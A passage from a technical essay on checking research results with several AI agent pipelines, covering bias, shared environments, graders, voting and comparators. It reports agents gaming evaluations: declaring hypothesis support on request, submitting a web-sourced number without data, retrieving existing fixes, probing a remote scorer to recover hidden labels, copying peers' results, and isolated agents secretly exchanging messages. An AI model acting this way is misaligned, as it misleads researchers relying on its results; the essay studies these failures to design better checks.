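Fixing the analysis also doesn't protect the final step, where an agent turns estimates into a conclusion. When Alizadeh and colleagues told agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of its runs that declared support rose from 10% to 90%. Codex's share rose only from 15% to 25%. The researchers attribute Claude Code's change mostly to missing decision rules, since 12 of its 20 plans did not state what would count as support, and at least 10 of those 12 runs declared it. But 18 of the 20 runs declared support, so at least six of the eight runs with a stated rule did too. A rule that the agent both writes and applies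 therefore seems to offer little protection. A team could instead write the rule and have a script apply it.

### Peer review and imitation

In the market pilot, agents revised their analyses after receiving written reviews from other AI agents. The spread of estimates stayed almost unchanged for all six hypotheses, even though 42% of agents changed their measure. Across the hypotheses, 28% of estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

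The agents then saw the five top-rated reports, and the spread within the measures they converged on fell by 80% to 99%. Gao and Xiao attribute this mainly to imitation. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratios in the top reports. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, but 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the agents had worked out which measure was better, they should have moved mostly in one direction.

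After two pipelines have read the same reports, agreement between them provides little evidence beyond what those reports contain. A team that wants an independent check should record each pipeline's result before either has seen the other's. In trial runs where the pilot's agents could access one another's files, some copied results without being told to share them.

Review was more useful when it had a narrower purpose. Gao and Xiao later built a workflow in which one agent lists the possible choices for a published study, another rates them, a third writes the code and a fourth checks that code against the agreed choices. Across ten studies, the reviewers found five faults serious enough to block the results and about 40 other major ones. One agent had let the real effect contaminate a placebo test, which should find no effect. Another had mistaken an invalid procedure for a randomisation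 test. Both errors would have given plausible numbers. The workflow had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these faults the coding agent would have found by checking its own work.

### Disagreement and independent error

The table shows what differed in the main experiments. In all of them, some runs also differed only by chance.

| Study | Models | Scaffolds | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
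| Bertran and colleagues | Four | One | Five attitudes to the hypothesis |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Two, each in its own scaffold | Two | Neutral, stated belief, or told to seek support |
| Gao and Xiao, main pilot | Two | One | The same for all |
| Gao and Xiao, Codex check | Two others | A different one | The same as in the pilot |
| Miao and colleagues, main experiment | One | One | Two opposing beliefs per question |

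None of these experiments assigned different decomposition plans. Agents either devised their own plans or, in the study by Miao and colleagues, all followed the same ten rounds. The results show that workflows for the same dataset can vary a great deal, but they don't show that this variation makes errors more independent.

Spread between analysts reveals only the effects of choices on which they differ. A simple way to write one pipeline's estimate is

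estimate = true effect + shared error + effect of its own choices

In the back-pain example, suppose the mislabelled dropouts reduce the apparent effect from 5 points to 4 in every pipeline. Suppose also that 150 pipelines analyse the file, and their different choices spread the estimates around 4 with a standard deviation of 2 points. The results will look very diverse, but their average will still be close to 4. Its 95% confidence interval will be roughly 3.7 to 4.3, which excludes the true effect of 5, and adding more pipelines will only narrow the interval around 4.

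A shared error can also come from the models' training. In early tests by Bertran and colleagues, some agents reported the published soccer results from memory instead of analysing the data. Two pipelines that did this would agree even if their plans differed. The researchers had an auditor read the full record of each run, partly to catch such cases, and they warn that models may share other blind spots.

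Counting errors requires a right answer, which most of these datasets lack. Miao and colleagues created one by scrambling the immigration data so that immigration had no real connection to attitudes. Agents with opposing beliefs still reported effects that differed by an average of 0.008, all of it error because the true gap was zero. The average gap on the real data was 0.020.

Judging analyses one at a time is a poor way to find such errors. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the analyses of the real data, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample. The reviewers saw a summary of the analysis the agent chose but not the 99 it rejected. Each analysis could be defensible by itself even though the agent chose it in a biased way.

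### The missing test of different plans

No published experiment appears to have assigned agents different decomposition plans for the same research questions and measured how often they fail together. The closest studies each lack part of this. *OrchestraBench* compares two plans on the same tasks, but neither plan ever produces a wrong final answer. The tax study predicts correlated errors among agents, but it varies only how many agents share the five steps, not the steps themselves. *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025) found that LangGraph agents more often lacked necessary knowledge or wrote redundant code, while ReAct agents had more trouble with long contexts. These counts don't show whether the agents failed on the same tasks.

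Some systems that split up work already depend on runs failing independently, although it is not known whether they do. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that divides a task into small steps, runs each step several times and takes a vote. Its basic model assumes that if one run of a language model is wrong with probability p, two runs are both wrong with probability p². This is Eckhardt and Lee's formula without the variance in difficulty. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes agents that all use one model and vote on how to split a task, and it treats correlated errors as an open problem.

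A team could test this directly by simulating 40 datasets with known effects and planting one error from the back-pain table in each. One model in one scaffold would analyse every dataset five times with the matching plan and five times with the simulation plan, for 400 runs. The team would then compare joint failures across the two plans with the rerun baseline. Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 per analysis, so the test would cost about $670. With only 40 datasets, it could detect a large effect but probably not a small one.

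The team would have to check that agents followed their plans. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), models re-analysed published studies with varying amounts of detail about the original methods. Once a model had found a plausible way to connect the claim to the data, more detail had little effect on its analysis. A vague instruction to "use a different approach" might likewise change little, so each plan should name its steps and the intermediate results the agent must save. This may lower the quality of the work, since Anthropic's research agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. The comparison should therefore report each plan's failure rate as well as the joint rate.

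## Shared environments, data and graders

Two pipelines with different scaffolds, libraries and plans may still run on the same machine image, read the same data file and send their answers to the same grader. A fault in any of these can affect both. Most of the evidence for this comes from benchmarks, where researchers run many agents in one setup and can sometimes tell from the logs that the setup caused a failure.

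### Six runs of one task

One CORE-Bench task had both environment faults described in the first section, an overlong folder path and broken data links. The agent has to run a classifier and report its AUC, a score for how well it separates two classes. The paper's code uses PyTorch's data loader with 16 helper processes. The folder path exceeded the 108-byte limit for the sockets that connect these processes, so the loader crashed. Setting the number of helpers to zero avoids the crash because the main process then loads the data itself.

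Nadgir and colleagues describe six runs of this task:

| Model and scaffold | Fault the agent met | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | Socket crash | Set helpers to zero | Pass |
| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | Socket crash | Set helpers to zero | Pass |
| Opus 4.6, OpenCode | Socket crash | Set helpers to zero | Pass |
| Opus 4.6, Claude Code | Socket crash | Set helpers to zero and got the right value | Fail (out of time) |
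| Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent | Links to another run's folder | Rebuilt the links and set helpers to zero before any crash | Pass |
| GPT-5.4, CORE-Agent | Links to a missing folder | Took a number from the web | Fail (wrong value) |

All four agents that hit the crash found its cause and made the same repair, although they used two models and three scaffolds. The crash could not produce a wrong number, because the code produced no number until the agent fixed it. The missing folder was more dangerous because it left GPT-5.4 without data but still able to submit an answer. The answer it submitted was the only wrong value in the six runs.

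Broken links also affected a third run, GPT-5.4's failed attempt at the heart-shape task. All three runs used CORE-Agent, so the fault probably came from how that scaffold's workspaces were set up. Changing the scaffold avoided the broken links but not the socket limit.

The links that Opus 4.6 repaired pointed to another run's folder. If that folder had contained an altered copy of the data, the paper's code would have run normally and returned a plausible but wrong value. Two pipelines with links to the same folder would then have agreed on that value.

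Agents are good at resolving obstacles they can see. When Nadgir and colleagues had people reproduce 20 papers with and without an agent, the agent fully or partly resolved all but two of the 114 obstacles it met. Some of these obstacles came from the machine image. One container (an isolated software environment that a team can copy between machines) lacked a small timing program, so the first command failed before the paper's code had started. Every pipeline that used that command in that image would have failed at the same point, but nobody would have mistaken the failures for a confirmed result.

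### Memory, time limits and busy servers

Hardware limits can also make pipelines fail together. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents solve in a command-line terminal. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the memory or processing power recommended for its task, and the loosest had no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting, and the share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

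Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended amount removed most of the infrastructure errors but barely changed the success rate, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the extra resources let agents use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests.

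In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some language models start by installing pandas, scikit-learn and other large packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other language models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. Two pipelines that use the same language model often choose the same packages, so a tight limit can make both fail. Anthropic did not measure how often different pipelines failed on the same task, so the size of this effect is unknown.

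The effect also depends on the kind of work. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, giving agents five times as much memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 points. A team that runs each pipeline once could easily miss a difference of this size. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a version of the same benchmark and found that scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used.

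Anthropic also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because the service that runs the model responds more slowly when busy. Anthropic has not measured this effect. Two pipelines with strict time limits that start at the same hour could therefore both run out of time, even on separate machines.

### A script that depended on the operating system

Memory limits usually cause a visible error, but an environment can also change a result without one. Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors* describes such a case from 2019. Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, was using a published Python script to check his group's research on compounds from cyanobacteria, and his values did not match the group's earlier calculations.

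The script processes calculations of chemical shifts, which chemists compare with measurements from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) to work out a molecule's structure. A flexible molecule can take several shapes, called conformers, each with its own shifts. The script combines these shifts, giving more weight to conformers with lower energy because they are more common. It reads the energies and shifts from separate files and, according to Chemistry World, failed to match them correctly on systems that do not sort file names by default.

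Suppose 90% of the molecules have shape A, with a shift of 4.0 parts per million, and 10% have shape B, with a shift of 5.0. The correct average is 4.1. If the script pairs each shape's energy with the other shape's shift, it returns 4.9. Both numbers look reasonable, and the script reports no error.

Neupane, Neupane and colleagues, the Hawaiʻi group, warned that the flaw could lead to incorrect conclusions. ChemistryViews reports that the group tested the script on Windows 10, Ubuntu 16 (a version of Linux) and two versions of macOS, and that it gave wrong results on Ubuntu and one version of macOS. According to Ars Technica, as quoted in LWN's *Distribution quote of the week*, the script gave wrong results on macOS Mojave but not on Mavericks. Apple changed its file system between the two versions, which probably explains the difference.

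The group's own values were off by less than 1 part per million, but Chemistry World notes that errors could be larger for other molecules. Other papers had cited the script more than 150 times, though some of them may not have used it.

The fault was found because the same script ran in two environments. If the group had used one standard Ubuntu image for everything, Luo's check would probably have reproduced the earlier value, whether it was right or wrong. If everyone had used Windows 10, the results would have been correct but the fault would have stayed hidden. Comparing Ubuntu with Mojave might not have exposed it either, because both gave wrong results, and those would have matched if the two systems happened to list the files in the same order.

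AI-written code can contain the same mistake. In a 2025 Python forum thread, *Should glob.glob() output be stable?*, a member of a bioinformatics team reported that their results had changed with the order in which their code listed files. An AI tool had written the code to rely on a fixed order. Python doesn't guarantee one, partly because sorting takes time and partly because operating systems order files differently. Two pipelines that use the same model may well both rely on a fixed order, so changing the scaffold would not expose the mistake.

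A team can test for this fault on a single operating system by shuffling the file listings in one pipeline. If the result changes, the code depends on an order it should not rely on. In an earlier thread with the same title as the Vice article, *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*, a contributor suggested using a tool to shuffle the listings and pointed out that the Reproducible Builds project already offers such tools.

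### Answers already in the data

Shared input can make two pipelines agree even when neither has done the research. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents could take a shortcut on 20 of the 45 tasks in CORE-Bench Hard, the benchmark's original hardest version. In one task, an agent could get the answer by counting rows in a file that came with the code. In another, it could guess the label of a blue line because the plotting library always assigns colours in the same order. Two different pipelines could both get the right answer this way, but their agreement would not show that the original paper's analysis can be reproduced.

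Cursor, which makes a code editor, measured similar behaviour on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software problems. It built an agent to read the logs and concluded that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix, instead of working it out, in 63% of the problems it solved. Cursor then blocked access to each project's change history and restricted internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Both models had relied on some of the same outside sources, although it is unclear from the scores whether they did so on the same problems.

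Reproducing a paper differs from most new research because the answer has already been published. If both pipelines can read the original results, they may both report the paper's number without deriving it. A team can guard against this by removing the results from the files it provides, restricting internet access and checking the logs for signs of copying.

Shared data preparation can also make both pipelines fail together. If a colleague converts the raw data into a table for both pipelines and drops some patients by mistake, both will analyse an incomplete set of patients. One pipeline should therefore download the raw data from the original source and prepare it separately. This exposes errors in the conversion, but not errors in the original records, such as the mislabelled dropouts in the back-pain example.

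### One grader for every pipeline

A faulty grader that only marks finished answers distorts the record of which pipelines failed. If agents see their scores while they work, a grader's faults can also change what they do.

Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the original 45 CORE-Bench Hard tasks:

| Error | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | 1 | The question asked for the highest value, but the key contained the lowest |
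| Unclear or faulty question | 3 | The question did not say which test dataset to use |
| Grading too strict | 7 | The key had the rounded value from a figure, so the exact value counted as wrong |
| Unsolvable task | 4 | The data was no longer online |

One faulty task had passed a check in which three runs of the code gave the same answer. Nadgir and colleagues suspected it only when several agents failed it without any apparent mistake. They ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied between runs. So when many good pipelines fail the same task, a team should check the task and the grader before concluding that the pipelines share a weakness.

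Grading errors can make independent pipelines look correlated. Suppose two pipelines each fail on 10% of tasks and their failures are independent, so φ is 0. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of tasks, the grader will mark both pipelines wrong on nearly all of these. Each pipeline then appears to fail on about 14.5% of tasks, and they appear to fail together on about 6%, which raises the measured φ to 0.31. A grader that is too lenient hides failures that the pipelines share.

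In some benchmarks, more than 5% of the tasks are faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Any study of coincident failures on such a benchmark should first remove the faulty tasks.

When agents optimise a score, the grader can mislead every search strategy in the same way, as the score for grouping books at Amazon could have done. Even after Chandran and colleagues added further criteria, none of the 15 runs met all three at once. In one run, the grader also could not process an unusually large batch of results within its ten-minute limit, causing eleven of the run's 30 experiments to fail in a row before a person intervened. A different search strategy would have lost those experiments too if it had submitted batches of that size.

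Keeping the grader on a separate machine does not solve this problem. In the weak-to-strong experiment at Anthropic, Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the agents' sandboxes and had the agents submit predictions to a remote scoring service. Some agents recovered labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. To save effort, they did this only for the five examples they were least sure about.

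Limiting the number of submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and still exploited the score. Harder test questions did not help on the mathematics and programming tasks either. Methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder questions, so these questions probably contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets. A second copy of the same grader, or a second grader with similar data, would not be an independent check.

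### Message boards and shared stores

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents its own sandbox, but the agents shared a forum for findings and a store for code. Of the three ways they tried to share findings, the best was to copy every finding into every sandbox, where agents could browse freely and come across results they would not have searched for. Having agents search a database, either by keyword or through a remote tool, worked less well.

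Sharing findings through a forum helps when the aim is to find a good method, but agents that have read the same findings no longer provide independent evidence when they agree. A team can still use a forum during the search, as long as the pipeline that checks the final result has no access to it.

A message with correct content can also do damage if something goes wrong in transmission. Chandran and colleagues found that when agents exchange structured messages, either agent can corrupt the other's input without any visible error. A multi-agent pipeline can therefore have a fault that no single agent produced.

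Pipelines may also share unintended channels, such as a cache, a common storage account or a link to another run's folder. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, so teams need to verify that their pipelines are isolated.

A simple test of isolation is to place a file containing a unique phrase in one pipeline's workspace, then search the other pipeline's files and logs for that phrase. The team should also try to open one workspace from the other with the agents' permissions. For their study with human participants, Nadgir and colleagues started a new machine for every attempt or fully reset the old one. This prevents leftover files from carrying information between attempts but does not block a shared network service.

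### What to keep standard and what to vary

Using one standard environment makes results easier to reproduce, because other researchers can run the exact machine image. It also keeps one scaffold from having more memory than another, which would make a comparison unfair. Anthropic says the ideal is to run every evaluation under the same hardware conditions.

These arguments apply more to measuring pipelines than to checking a result. A team should hold the environment fixed when measuring how much a new scaffold helps, but when checking whether a particular number is right, it should also derive the number in a second environment, because a standard image reproduces its own faults along with the result. The second environment can be documented just as well as the first. ChemistryViews points out that papers seldom state which operating system the researchers used, and stating it would have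 helped readers of the affected chemistry papers whether or not the system was a standard one.

| Part | Keep the same | Change for the second pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Machine image | While comparing scaffolds, libraries or plans | Operating system, folder paths and file order, for the final check |
| Memory and time | Limits well above normal needs | Usually nothing |
| Data | The original source | The download and all preparation |
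| Grader | While comparing scores | The grading code and the test data |
| Files and messages | Nothing | Separate storage, accounts and logs |

Memory and time limits can usually stay the same across pipelines, because setting them generously prevents most of the failures they cause. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each container a certain amount of memory and stopping it only when it reaches a higher limit, such as three times the recommended amount on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

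If pipelines disagree, the team can run each one in the other's environment. Suppose pipeline A gives 4.1 on Windows and pipeline B gives 4.9 on Ubuntu. If both give 4.1 on Windows and 4.9 on Ubuntu, the environment explains the difference. If A gives 4.1 and B gives 4.9 on both systems, the cause is in the pipelines themselves. The test takes two extra runs if the pipelines are deterministic, and a few repeats of each combination if they are not.

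A second environment also takes work to build and maintain. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in one benchmark because of infrastructure difficulties. A team with little time should start with the parts that can produce a wrong value without raising an error, mainly data preparation, grading and file order. It can leave the socket limit to the agents.

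## Comparing the results of different pipelines

Once several pipelines have answered the same question, a team needs a rule for turning their results into a decision. It can take the majority answer, accept a result only if all the pipelines agree, or investigate every disagreement. These rules catch different errors, but none catches an error that every pipeline makes in the same way.

### Voting, agreement and investigation

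On the drug-sensitivity task from CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 gave the right answer in one scaffold and reported the same wrong quantity in two others, so a majority vote among the three would return the wrong answer. A team that required all three to agree would get no answer, which is safer. Investigating the disagreement could have resolved it, because the logs show which of the benchmark's four scores each pipeline reported.

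Majority voting needs at least three pipelines, and their answers must be similar enough to count as votes for the same thing. It needs no human work, and it removes an error that only one pipeline makes. With three versions, the result is sure to be correct only if at most one version is faulty (*Diversity and Adjudication*, 2015).

A team can require agreement with only two pipelines, but it also needs a safe response when they disagree. According to Knight and Leveson, the Airbus A310 system, which uses paired programs, disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set threshold. A research team can simply hold back the result.

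Investigating disagreements requires logs, intermediate results and someone who can judge them. This rule takes the most resources, but it is the only one that can lead to fixing the faulty pipeline or clarifying the question. Asking the model to look again is a poor substitute. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a 2026 post on an experiment with six models, reports that prompts to reconsider answers for bias lowered scores on a bias test by between 2.3 and 22 percentage points, depending on the model, while prompts about misconceptions raised scores on a truthfulness test. Reconsidering helped where models had been wrong but did harm where they had been right, and a team checking an unknown result can't tell which case it is in.

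### Three pipelines that each err 10% of the time

The common-cause formula from the section on measurement shows how much voting can reduce errors. Suppose each of three pipelines gets 10% of questions wrong, and pipelines that get the same question wrong give the same wrong answer. Suppose also that part of the 10% is common error, which affects all three pipelines on the same questions, and that the rest is independent.

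To illustrate the calculation, we assume that 8 of the 10 points are common to three reruns of one pipeline, and that 3 are common to three varied pipelines. No study has measured these shares for research pipelines.

With common errors on 3% of questions, each pipeline must err for its own reasons on about 7.22% of the other questions. At least two of the three then err on 3 × 0.0722² − 2 × 0.0722³, or about 1.49%, of those questions. The majority is therefore wrong on 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0149, or about 4.4%, of all questions. The table gives the same calculation for the other cases, and shows how often the three pipelines agree on a wrong answer and how often they disagree.

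| Pipelines | Common error (assumed) | Majority wrong | All three wrong | Some disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reruns | 8 points | 8.1% | 8.0% | 5.9% |
| Three varied pipelines | 3 points | 4.4% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| Three independent pipelines | 0 points | 2.8% | 0.1% | 27.0% |

Reruns barely improve on the 10% error rate of a single run. Varying the pipelines cuts the rate by more than half, but the gain depends on how much common error the variation removes. If 6 percentage points of common error remained instead of 3, the majority would be wrong 6.5% of the time. Common error also limited the gain from voting in the Knight-Leveson replication, where the circle fault caused nearly all the remaining failures.

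The last column matters to a team that investigates disagreements. The varied pipelines disagree on 195 of 1,000 questions, and the majority is right on 181 of those. Even if every investigation found the truth, investigating all 195 would correct 14 errors and leave the 30 questions on which all three pipelines give the same wrong answer.

Two varied pipelines may be a better choice. They disagree on 130 questions, and the first pipeline is wrong in half of those. If the team investigates them all, 35 of the first pipeline's 100 errors remain. A third pipeline would reduce that number only to 30 and require 65 more investigations. Even without investigating, requiring two pipelines to agree gives fewer wrong answers (3.5%) than a vote among three (4.4%), although it leaves 13% of questions unanswered.

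The assumption that wrong answers coincide suits yes-or-no questions but is pessimistic for most others. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) therefore distinguished agreement from correctness in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*. Suppose three independent pipelines choose among eleven possible answers and each wrong answer is equally likely. A wrong answer then gets a majority on only 0.3% of questions, compared with 2.8% if wrong answers always coincided. On another 2.5%, no answer gets a majority, so the team at least knows that something is wrong.

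### When a weaker pipeline cancels the gain

The calculation so far assumes that the varied pipelines are equally good. Often a team already uses its best scaffold, so the alternatives make more mistakes. Suppose the main pipeline still errs 10% of the time and the common error stays at 3 points. If the two alternatives each err 15% of the time, the majority is wrong on 6.0% of questions. At 20%, it is wrong on 8.0%, about the same as for three reruns of the main pipeline, so varying the pipelines gains nothing. At 25%, it is wrong on 10.4%, and the team would do better to run the main pipeline once.

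On CORE-Bench, with GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort, CORE-Agent also failed both tasks that Codex CLI failed. A majority vote among these two scaffolds and OpenCode could therefore do no better than Codex CLI alone, and it would do worse if CORE-Agent and OpenCode both failed any other task. This is likely, because CORE-Agent failed almost half of the tasks.

A team can instead give more weight to the pipelines that have been more reliable. When errors are independent and the questions are yes-or-no, the best weight for a pipeline is the natural logarithm of its odds of being right. A pipeline that errs 10% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of about 2.2. One that errs 25% of the time has odds of 3 to 1 and a weight of about 1.1. Two of the weaker pipelines together exactly balance the better one, so a pair any less reliable should never outvote it. When pipelines share errors,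 these weights give the weaker pair too much influence, because their agreement is less informative than the formula assumes.

A weak pipeline does less harm when the team requires agreement. If the second of two pipelines errs 20% of the time instead of 10%, the share of questions on which both are wrong rises only from 3.5% to 4.2%. But the pipelines disagree on about 22% of questions instead of 13%, and most of the additional disagreements are false alarms.

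### What the extra pipelines cost

N-version programming used to require paying N teams of programmers. Ron and colleagues conclude that coding agents have made it cheap to produce many versions, and The Shape of Code mentions another paper, from the same week, in which language models wrote 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages. Some attempts still fail, and judging by the share of programs that qualified in the Knight-Leveson replication, a team that wants three usable programs would probably need four or five attempts.

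A research pipeline takes more work than a single program because the team has to maintain it. Scaffolds change often, and an update can greatly change a scaffold's performance, as happened between the two versions of Codex CLI. The team therefore needs a separate set of test tasks for each alternative pipeline and has to rerun them after every update. The price of a run also varies. Nadgir and colleagues found that some Codex CLI configurations made heavy use of caching, which lowers the price of text the model has already processed, while CORE-Agent did not use it.

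Suppose that building and maintaining two alternative pipelines for a year costs $20,000 more than rerunning the main one. Under the earlier assumptions, the varied pipelines prevent about 37 wrong majorities in 1,000 questions. The extra cost per prevented error is then about $540 if the team checks 1,000 results a year, and about $11,000 if it checks 50. A person could probably check those 50 results carefully for less than $20,000.

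Human time may be the larger expense for a team that investigates disagreements, but an agent can reduce it. In Nadgir and colleagues' study with human participants, reproducing a result by hand took about 2.1 times as long as with an agent's help. But if the agent runs on the same model as the pipelines, the agent may repeat the mistake it is supposed to find.

The benefit of a second pipeline is harder to estimate than its cost. *Reasoning about the Reliability* describes the same difficulty in conventional software, where there is ample evidence that differently designed versions help on average but very little about how much. Without such a figure, the second pipeline's budget is easy to cut. arc42's *N-Version Redundancy* warns that budget pressure tends to push versions towards shared code, which removes the independence they were built to provide. In a research team, the sharing might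 start with a single data-cleaning script for both pipelines.

### Correct results that do not match

All of these rules assume that the team can tell whether two results agree. Random variation makes this hard even for plain numbers. CORE-Bench accepts an answer if it falls in a 95% prediction interval, the range in which one more run of the paper's code should land. If three runs give accuracies of 79.1%, 79.2% and 79.4%, the interval stretches from about 78.5% to 80.0%, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the true variation. A pipeline that used a slightly different method could easily report an accuracy inside that interval.

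If all three runs give the same value, the interval has zero width, so even a difference in the tenth decimal place counts as an error. Nadgir and colleagues added a small tolerance for such cases.

A tolerance also makes majorities ambiguous. Suppose three pipelines report 79.0, 79.4 and 79.8, and values within 0.5 of each other count as equal. The middle value matches both of the others, but those two don't match each other. One solution is to report the median, here 79.4. The median of three values is never the most extreme one, but it doesn't show when all three are far apart.

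Some answers differ only in form. Nadgir and colleagues changed the grading script to accept both the full name of a university and its abbreviation, and to treat the word "True" as equal to the logical value. Other mismatches came from ambiguous questions. One question required a p-value from a statistical test, but the paper's code produced three, so the researchers accepted all of them. Two pipelines could report different p-values from those three without either making a mistake.

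Tolerances do not help when a tiny numerical difference changes what a program does next. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that programs that compare numbers of limited precision can't guarantee consistent results. Correct versions may then produce completely different outputs, and a vote may produce no majority.

In the back-pain study, for example, the plan might be to adjust for age only if its p-value is below 0.05. One pipeline computes 0.0499999999 and adjusts. The other adds the same numbers in a different order, gets 0.0500000001 and doesn't adjust. The first might report that the course lowered pain by 5 points and the second by 3. Both followed the plan, but their final answers differ by far more than any sensible tolerance would allow.

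Adding a tolerance to the comparison only moves the value near which the pipelines can disagree. If both treat anything up to 0.051 as below the threshold, they can disagree in the same way about a value near 0.051. The ambiguous angle in the Knight-Leveson replication is a related case, since comparing numbers to six digits made two equivalent formulas give different answers. In practice, each pipeline can report any close decision and run the analysis both ways. The team can then compare the two adjusted results with each other, and likewise the two unadjusted results.

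Conclusions written in prose are even harder to compare. "The course reduces pain" and "the course may modestly help some patients" could describe the same estimate or two very different ones. The team can avoid much of this ambiguity by having every pipeline fill in the same form, with the estimate, its unit, its confidence interval, the patients it covers and the verdict under a rule fixed in advance. Comparing the forms would show whether two pipelines disagree about the data or only about how to describe it.

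When only text is available, the outcome can depend on the method of comparison. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that keyword search, a common way to judge whether a model refused a harmful request, mistook long explanations of a refusal for partial compliance. This error would have created or reversed five findings, so the study used a language model as the judge instead. However, a judge built on the same model as the pipelines may find their shared mistake convincing.

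### Faults in the comparator

All the pipelines share the comparator, the program or person that decides whether their results match. arc42 calls the equivalent part of an N-version system, the voter, a single point of failure, and advises keeping it simple and checking it separately.

An error of this kind was nearly published in the safety-benchmark study. A bug in the code that extracted multiple-choice answers from the models' responses produced a 48-percentage-point gap on one benchmark. The scores looked normal enough that only reading the responses alongside them revealed the bug.

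False matches are more dangerous than false mismatches, which waste time but which the team will notice. For example, if the comparator records a zero whenever it can't find a number, two pipelines with unreadable answers will appear to agree. A team can test for both faults by using pairs of results that the team already knows should or shouldn't match. The comparator should match 79.2% with 0.792, and 0.493 with 0.4929241. It should not match two missing answers, or two scores for different quantities that happen to be close.

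### Choosing a pipeline without knowing the answer

When pipelines disagree, a real selector has to choose using only the question, the logs and the answers themselves, whereas an oracle router knows which answers are right. If these contain no useful clue, choosing among Opus 4.5's three scaffolds for each CORE-Bench task amounts to picking at random, which would score 84.6% on average. Always using Claude Code scores 89.7%, and the oracle scores 100%.

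An agent's stated confidence can be far too low to take at face value when comparing results. Nadgir and colleagues ran agents repeatedly with Codex CLI and asked them after every run how confident they were. The agents' mean stated confidence was 32.1%, but 93% of the runs passed.

For all five agents tested, confidence seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones no better than random guessing. Low confidence alone would not matter, because an agent that gave 35% to every right answer and 10% to every wrong one would be a perfect selector despite being badly calibrated. The agents' confidence fell as more commands failed during a run, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to success. An agent may recover well from many errors, or compute the wrong quantity without any command failing.

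The evidence is limited, because only about 7% of the runs failed and all of them used the same scaffold. Still, a team that chose the most confident pipeline would mostly be choosing the one with the fewest error messages. This would favour scaffolds that display fewer errors, regardless of accuracy. Before relying on any selector, a team should test it on new tasks with known answers and compare it with the best single pipeline.

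### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, government AI safety institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B. One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in the UK and 96.4% in the US.

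The teams shared their code and logs, read the model's responses together and traced the differences to output parsing, the step that finds the final answer in a response, and to the limit on how many tokens the model could write. A parser can miss an answer in an unexpected format, and a low limit can cut off a solution before the model reaches the answer. In both cases, the team records a failure unrelated to the model's mathematical ability. After the debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, almost the same as the American score.

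Taking the median of the original scores would have given 94.8%, but nobody would have learned what was wrong with Singapore's setup. Agreement between the teams would not have ruled out an error either, because if all three had used Singapore's original settings, they would probably have agreed on a score about six points too low.

The teams' scores also differed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The UK team got 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7. The US team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the others gave basic ones. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes linked the gap to these choices and did not correct any of the scores. How well the model reads depends partly on how much help it gets, so the teams thought it more informative to report a range of scores across different prompts.

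The mathematics result prompted the safety-benchmark study described above, which led to a similar diagnosis. In one of its scaffolds, the model split each question into parts and handled them in separate calls, and safety scores fell by 7.3 points. A trace of 1,285 of the calls showed that the scaffold had almost always dropped the multiple-choice options, so the models were answering a different kind of question. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 89% of the apparent loss of safety.
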